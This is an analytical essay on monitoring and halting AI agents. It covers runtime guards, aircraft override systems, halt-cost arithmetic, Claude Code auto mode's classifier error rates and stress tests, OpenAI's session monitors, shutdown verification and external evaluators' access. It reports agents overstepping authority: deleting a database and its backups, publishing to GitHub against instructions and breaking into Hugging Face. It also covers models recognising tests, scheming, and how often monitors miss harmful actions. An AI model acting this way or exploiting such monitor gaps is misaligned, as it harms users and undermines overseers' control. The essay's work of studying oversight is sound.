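With *b* = 8 and 25 metres to go, the limit is 20 metres per second. A monitor that intervened only after a collision, or even at 21 metres per second, would be too late.

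For the shop, the fallback could be a backup of the orders. A simple program could restore the latest backup on a spare machine, count the orders and hold the deletion if any were missing. The program wouldn't have to work out whether anything still reads the column. The backup must be somewhere the agent can't access, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a monitor doesn't get harder to verify as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again each time that controller changes. This helps when a supplier keeps updating its AI model. They also warn that the monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it, and that the monitor's guarantee holds only if the real system behaves like the model of it used to design the monitor.

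Testing alone can't provide enough confidence in a system when failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about 50%. Commercial aircraft may have at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so testing to that standard would take around 115,000 years.

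Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding AI components with "guards", which check behaviour during operation and intervene when a check fails. They call a guard assured if it doesn't rely on AI and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. An unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set airspace can have an assured guard, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back.

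A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to detect pedestrians, which usually requires AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same picture of the road would have made the same error. Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar problem with language models, since understanding the context of a request often requires AI.

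They also warn against multiplying the failure rates of a system and its guard, because no feasible test can confirm that the two fail independently.

Even an imperfect guard can be useful as a middle layer. Nuclear power stations have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a very high standard. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, but it doesn't have to guarantee safety.

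### Two aircraft systems that could overrule the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter jet is a successful example of this design. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot.

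In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He couldn't respond to the cockpit's audible warnings or to his instructor, who shouted three times over the radio, so a checker that could only warn would not have helped. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

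Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a needless climb could endanger a pilot flying low on purpose or close to other aircraft. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to climb. In development tests, it carried out 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.18%.

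*Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 F-16 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots (one aircraft carried two). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts probably differ because they come from different dates and include different aircraft. Crediting a save also requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science reports two cases in which the Air Force credits the system with saving pilots who woke during the automatic climb and helped with the recovery.

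None of these sources gives figures for how many needless climbs the system has made in service or how many crashes it failed to prevent. The saves are good evidence that it has prevented deaths, but they don't provide an error rate.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could also act against the pilots. It was part of the flight controls rather than a separate checker, and pushed the nose down to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, investigators found that faulty data from a single sensor caused MCAS to force two aircraft into repeated dives from which the pilots couldn't recover. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

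One faulty sensor can do so much damage because the danger a protective system looks for is usually rare. Suppose a dangerous pitch-up occurs once in a million flights and a sensor falsely reports one once in 100,000. Ten out of eleven activations would then be false. KSL's *US House report* says that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service. If two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is a reason for the system not to push the nose down.

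The pilots were also a weaker safeguard than the design assumed. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds, while Boeing's test data showed that diagnosing and responding to an MCAS activation in a simulator took more than ten. KSL reports that Boeing had concealed the system's existence from pilots. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, rather than a single technical mistake.

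Auto GCAS and MCAS could both move an aircraft without the pilot's consent, so this power alone doesn't explain their different results. Auto GCAS acts on a predicted collision and then returns control to the pilot. MCAS acted repeatedly on one bad reading, and the pilots who had to correct it didn't know enough about it.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose an action will cause harm with probability *p*. Let *C* be the cost of stopping it needlessly and *L* the loss if it goes ahead and does harm. Letting it run costs *pL* on average, while stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

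*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a needless stop costs the shop $50 of the engineer's time and losing the orders would cost $100,000, the threshold is about 0.05%. The agent's 97% confidence implies a 3% risk, which is 60 times the threshold, so the engineer should stop the change even if she fully believes the agent. On a test copy that costs $50 to rebuild, the threshold would be 50%, so she should let the same change run.

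The rule doesn't specify the source of *p*, which could be the agent's own figure, a second estimate or a cautious Bayesian bound. The rule also assumes that stopping a harmful action prevents the whole loss.

For a monitor that only raises an alarm, *p* depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful actions and

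0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 stops is justified, although the monitor looks accurate by either rate. The next table keeps the 95% detection rate and varies only the false alarms. The last column gives the loss from a harmful action, as a multiple of the cost of a needless stop, above which halting on every alarm pays.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that are justified | Halting pays if *L*/*C* is above |
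|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.3% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 1.1 |

A monitor can be useful even if few of its stops are justified. With the shop's figures, *L* is 2,000 times *C*, so halting is worthwhile in every row. But if the 9,999 needless stops all go to one engineer, she may start approving them without looking. The detection rate would then no longer describe what gets stopped.

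### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier built on another Claude model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files within the project, but does check other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

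The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations or the output of its tools. If the shop's agent called its deletion "low risk", the classifier wouldn't receive that rating. Anthropic made this choice partly so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. In its tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went too far.

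The check has two stages. A fast first stage, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case and may allow it. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
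| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. With only 52 cases, a 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss more of those.

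If 100 in a million actions were harmful and these rates applied, the full system would stop 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. The first stage alone would stop 93 harmful actions and about 85,000 harmless ones. The second stage therefore avoids about 81,000 needless stops but lets roughly ten more harmful actions through. Adding it is worthwhile unless letting a harmful action through is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a needless stop.

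Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the agent continue after a block. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The system stops the agent and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would prevent almost all long jobs from finishing, because an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

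But the second stage is also harder to justify when a false alarm costs little. If a false alarm costs the shop ten cents of computing time, losing the orders costs a million times as much, far above 7,800. For commands that touch the production database, the shop would do better with the stricter first stage alone. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

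In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A backup check or a limit on airspace doesn't depend on judging what someone meant. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the classifier is an unassured guard. In the blog post *You've got it*, henryaj makes a similar comparison with Auto GCAS, which is a different kind of system from the pilot, whereas two Claude models may have the same blind spots.

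An outside stress test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios that varied in the scope of the request and the risk of the environment, among other things. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 (70.3%). The other 51 misses must therefore have come from actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so improving the classifier would not prevent them.

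The stress test concentrated on difficult requests, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification, so the 81% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It does show that the monitor's miss rate isn't fixed at Anthropic's 17%. An organisation whose requests are often vague could get a much higher rate.

Anthropic later reported further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

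Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make agents take harmful actions. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the monitor, so the test could hardly measure what the monitor added. The effect is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex agent, where automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

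### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it published them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

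OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of cases, so an outsider can't do the base-rate calculation. The situations also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions in the rerun.

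The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before taking effect. Its severity would be low if rated by what happened, but might be higher if rated by what the command could have done.

OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but we can't learn much about rare failures from a few weeks of limited use.

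Some monitoring happens only after the work is done. AiNews reports that OpenAI also uses its GPT-5.4 model to review complete records of internal agent sessions and assign each session a severity level within 30 minutes of its end. Such a review can uncover patterns and improve later safeguards, but it couldn't have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

Circumstances can change between a gate's approval of an action and the action itself. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) studies an AI planner that proposes changes to a mobile phone network, such as putting a transmitter to sleep when demand is low. The gate compares the planner's own risk score with the gate's estimate and fetches more evidence if needed, for example about the capacity of neighbouring transmitters. Just before releasing the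 command, it checks that nobody has changed the relevant settings since the approval.

This last check sometimes refuses a command that was fine when the gate approved it. In a radio emulation, 77.3% of commands arrived on time when the planner didn't respond to such refusals, and 89.9% did when it immediately sent the command again. In the shop, the engineer might approve the deletion at 10:00, and a colleague might install a program that reads the column at 10:15. If the agent runs the command at 10:30, her approval is no longer good evidence that the deletion is safe.

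### How much people catch

The alternative to auto mode is a person who reads permission requests. In the study behind Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

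The published counts make it possible to work out how much a person would add to the monitor:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so even a person and a program can make the same errors.

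Anthropic sells the product, and the test conditions may have made people perform worse than they normally would. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. The study also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it gives only one of the two error rates needed to compare the consequences of mistakes.

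Anthropic also cites users' 97% approval rate for permission requests as a sign that many don't read them. On its own, this rate is weak evidence, because if 99.9% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, which is stronger evidence. People seem to engage more with a few decisions about the direction of the work than with a long series of commands.

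Anthropic compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

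If one command in 10,000 would cost the shop $100,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of such commands saves an average of $1.36 per request. A minute of an engineer's time could easily cost that much. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer argues on similar grounds against human review before every decision. He compares it to the British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each motor vehicle. He prefers live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system, and would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. The shop could likewise have the engineer review only the few commands that touch the production database, and give her enough time and information to judge them.

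### When people may overrule an algorithm

In American bail hearings, judges often receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial, and they may override it. The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops statistical methods for cases where some outcomes are missing in this way.

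They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

A simple calculation shows why undirected overrides do damage. Suppose an algorithm makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 80% of the time. If a person reverses 10% of its decisions at random, accuracy falls to

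0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases the person chooses to reverse. A person's power to overrule is therefore most useful when they have information the algorithm lacks, as in the off-switch game.

Evidence from other tasks is broadly consistent with the bail study. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on those that involved creating something.

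These experiments cover many ways for people and AI to work together besides overrides, and most of their AI systems predate today's coding agents. Still, they undermine the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer. The bail study also shows that an average can hide large differences between people. A company that records overrides and their results could give the power to override to those who use it well, once it has enough outcomes to tell skill from luck.

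### Checking that a halt worked

A correct decision to halt an AI agent is of little use if the work continues. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the programs it has started. The agent may also have delegated work to another agent or scheduled a task for later. Saved instructions or altered settings could restart the work after everyone believes it has ended.

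Suppose the shop's agent has launched a script that removes old order data in small batches. The engineer notices the mistake and closes the agent's window. The script keeps running because it is a separate program with its own access to the database.

Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown based on records of everything the agent has started or delegated:

1. A shutdown controller, which the agent can't modify, uses the records to find all related work.
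2. It disables anything that would start when the agent stops, such as a task that begins when a regular signal from the agent ends. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over first.
3. It stops the agent, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
4. An independent verifier looks for processes that are still running, tasks that are still waiting and permissions that still work.

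The verifier only has to establish whether certain programs are running and certain permissions are still valid. It can do this without understanding the agent's plan, and the task is much easier than judging whether a deletion is safe. Ordinary software can do it, so the check is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's assured guard than a classifier is. In an emergency, the stop comes before the verification, because waiting for a complete check would let the harm continue for longer.

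A failed halt can be expensive even if ordering it was right. If halting prevents the loss only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*)

With the shop's figures and *s* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, so the engineer should still stop a change with a 3% risk. But the expected cost of stopping it rises from about $49 to about $1,549. Almost all of that cost comes from cases in which the harmful work continues. A verifier that finds the script quickly could prevent part of that loss.

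Lu reports no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how often shutdowns fail or how reliably a verifier would notice. The design also depends on complete records, because if some are missing, the controller may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the agent's. Lu recommends checking the agent's configuration and any saved state it will reuse before anyone restarts it. Shutdown can't reliably undo changes already outside the operator's control. For example, if the agent had sent incorrect order data to an outside accounting service, the shop would have to ask that service to correct its records.

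## Outside evaluators at AI companies: access and powers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". The index, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Like the shop agent's 97%, this is a self-reported estimate, but it covers a whole company's work, and outsiders don't have the records to recompute it.

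The figure matters beyond Anthropic. After a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, researchers worried about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful models by itself, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What a test of the index would need

To test the 26%, a checker would need several things from Anthropic:

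- the definition of "leads", with rulings on borderline cases
- a complete list of research jobs for both months, including abandoned ones
- the logs and code behind a random sample of those jobs
- the rating models, their instructions and the scores they gave
- private interviews with people who worked on the sampled jobs

The share of work that Claude leads depends on whether Anthropic counts jobs or hours. If Claude leads 26 one-hour jobs and people lead 74 five-hour jobs, Claude leads 26% of the jobs but only about 7% of the hours.

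The checker could rerun the ratings if given the rating models and their instructions. A match would show that Anthropic's procedure gives 26%, but not that the procedure is sound. To test its soundness, people who hadn't seen the scores would have to rate a sample themselves. With 400 randomly chosen jobs, they could measure the share to within about 4 percentage points.

Errors by the rating models could push the index up or down. Let *s* be the true share of jobs that Claude leads, *t* the share of those jobs that the raters recognise, and *f* the share of all other jobs that they wrongly credit to Claude. Then

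index = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

An index of 26% means a true share of 20% if *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, and 35% if *t* = 70% and *f* = 2%.

The February figure narrows the range. The index would have equalled *f* even if Claude had led nothing that month, so *f* must have been under 1%. If the error rates then stayed the same, the true share in August was at least 25%. But they may have changed, because Claude probably worked on more jobs in August, and more of those may have been borderline. A Claude model might also rate Claude too favourably, although the bias that Khullar and colleagues found depended mostly on the action being presented as the model's own earlier turn.

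In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. A reviewer can judge an argument about risk without establishing whether the 26% figure is right, so the review does not replace recomputing the index.

The value of a check depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, each with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word than the one before. At level 1, an auditor examines a system for a limited time. At level 4, auditors verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A level 1 auditor of the index might accept Anthropic's list of jobs as complete, while a level 4 auditor would have to test that, for instance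 by comparing the listed jobs with the computing power Anthropic used.

### What tests of a finished model can miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that a company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. First, the company may have used the model internally long before release. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, models can recognise tests, and good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The paper names four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, that speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested.

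In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Sometimes evaluators can't fully test even the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, so the public had to rely on the company's account.

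Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how a model developed. The main concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. A model may not yet meet both conditions halfway through training, so an earlier checkpoint could reveal scheming that evaluators would miss in the final model. Apollo considers this likely but says it is very uncertain.

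Under the proposal, evaluators would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the data and rewards used in training, and review the developer's record of what it changed during training. The record matters because corrections add up. If a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning, it might train the model on more pleasant examples. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model not to write such passages, and evaluators can no longer learn much from their absence. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable.

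Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument about corrections doesn't depend on that interest, and a developer has little commercial reason to look for a problem that customers can't see.

Deeper access also exposes trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by making evaluators work on its own machines and limiting what they can send out. Evaluators can still remember an algorithm, so developers usually protect it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

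### From approved posts to staff inside the company

When outside evaluation began, the companies firmly controlled what the public saw. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that outside testers had received early and final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

When METR reviewed a 2025 report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw an unredacted draft of an internal review and unredacted sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's assessment. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust METR's interpretation of them.

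In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR had access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted text. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that year, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post.

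The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure for change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that this might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings barely influenced decisions.

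On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter with five minimum conditions, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators may report disagreements.
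3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process before publication is limited in time and may protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies can't punish unflattering findings, for example through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

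Some signatories work for organisations that companies might embed, including METR and Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. The conditions cover what evaluators may see and publish, but give them no power to delay or stop anything.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the first large arrangement of this kind on October 15, 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to examine that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

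According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. If METR's access includes the records behind the automation index, it could try to recompute the 26%.

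Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly question redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

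Because first-tier evaluators need the company's approval to publish, readers can learn less from their published reviews. If ten of these evaluators finished reviews, four of them unfavourable, and a company approved only the favourable ones, the public would see only the six favourable reviews. Anthropic hasn't been shown to do this, but readers couldn't tell from the published reviews alone.

According to the Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open during the talks. The companies still choose who evaluates them.

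### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring of AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

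On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table is based on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and, for Transluce, on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems |
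| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI's own post-training evaluations |

No reported term lets any of the four delay or stop a training run or a release.

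Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

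1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind an attempt would be noticed.

Testing specific claims makes it clear what would count against the developer. The third claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm, because one clear attempt disproves it. If Apollo reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 sessions in a million. If reviewers recognised only half of all attempts, the rate could be twice that, or 600 in a million. How strongly a clean result supports the third claim therefore depends on the fourth.

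Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, or because of security risks or intellectual property.

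Under another rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. An example would be an employee's claim that a team ignored a warning during training. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know what it was.

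Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest others. Such a list can miss important witnesses even if OpenAI compiles it in good faith. If two of 100 relevant employees know about a problem and OpenAI approves 20 of the 100 at random, there is a 64% chance that neither is on the list. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an unapproved employee contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees who want to report a problem in confidence.

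METR has more freedom to choose what it investigates. Within the selected training run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and can adapt its experiments to what it finds. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI says the assessments by Goodfire, which specialises in model internals, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but work done mainly to help the developer's researchers is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

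### Whether this is employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that their access is very narrow. She said only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

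Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support that view. An ordinary employee doesn't need permission for each conversation with a colleague, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions call for candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff. The agreements are still a real improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had to approve the post.

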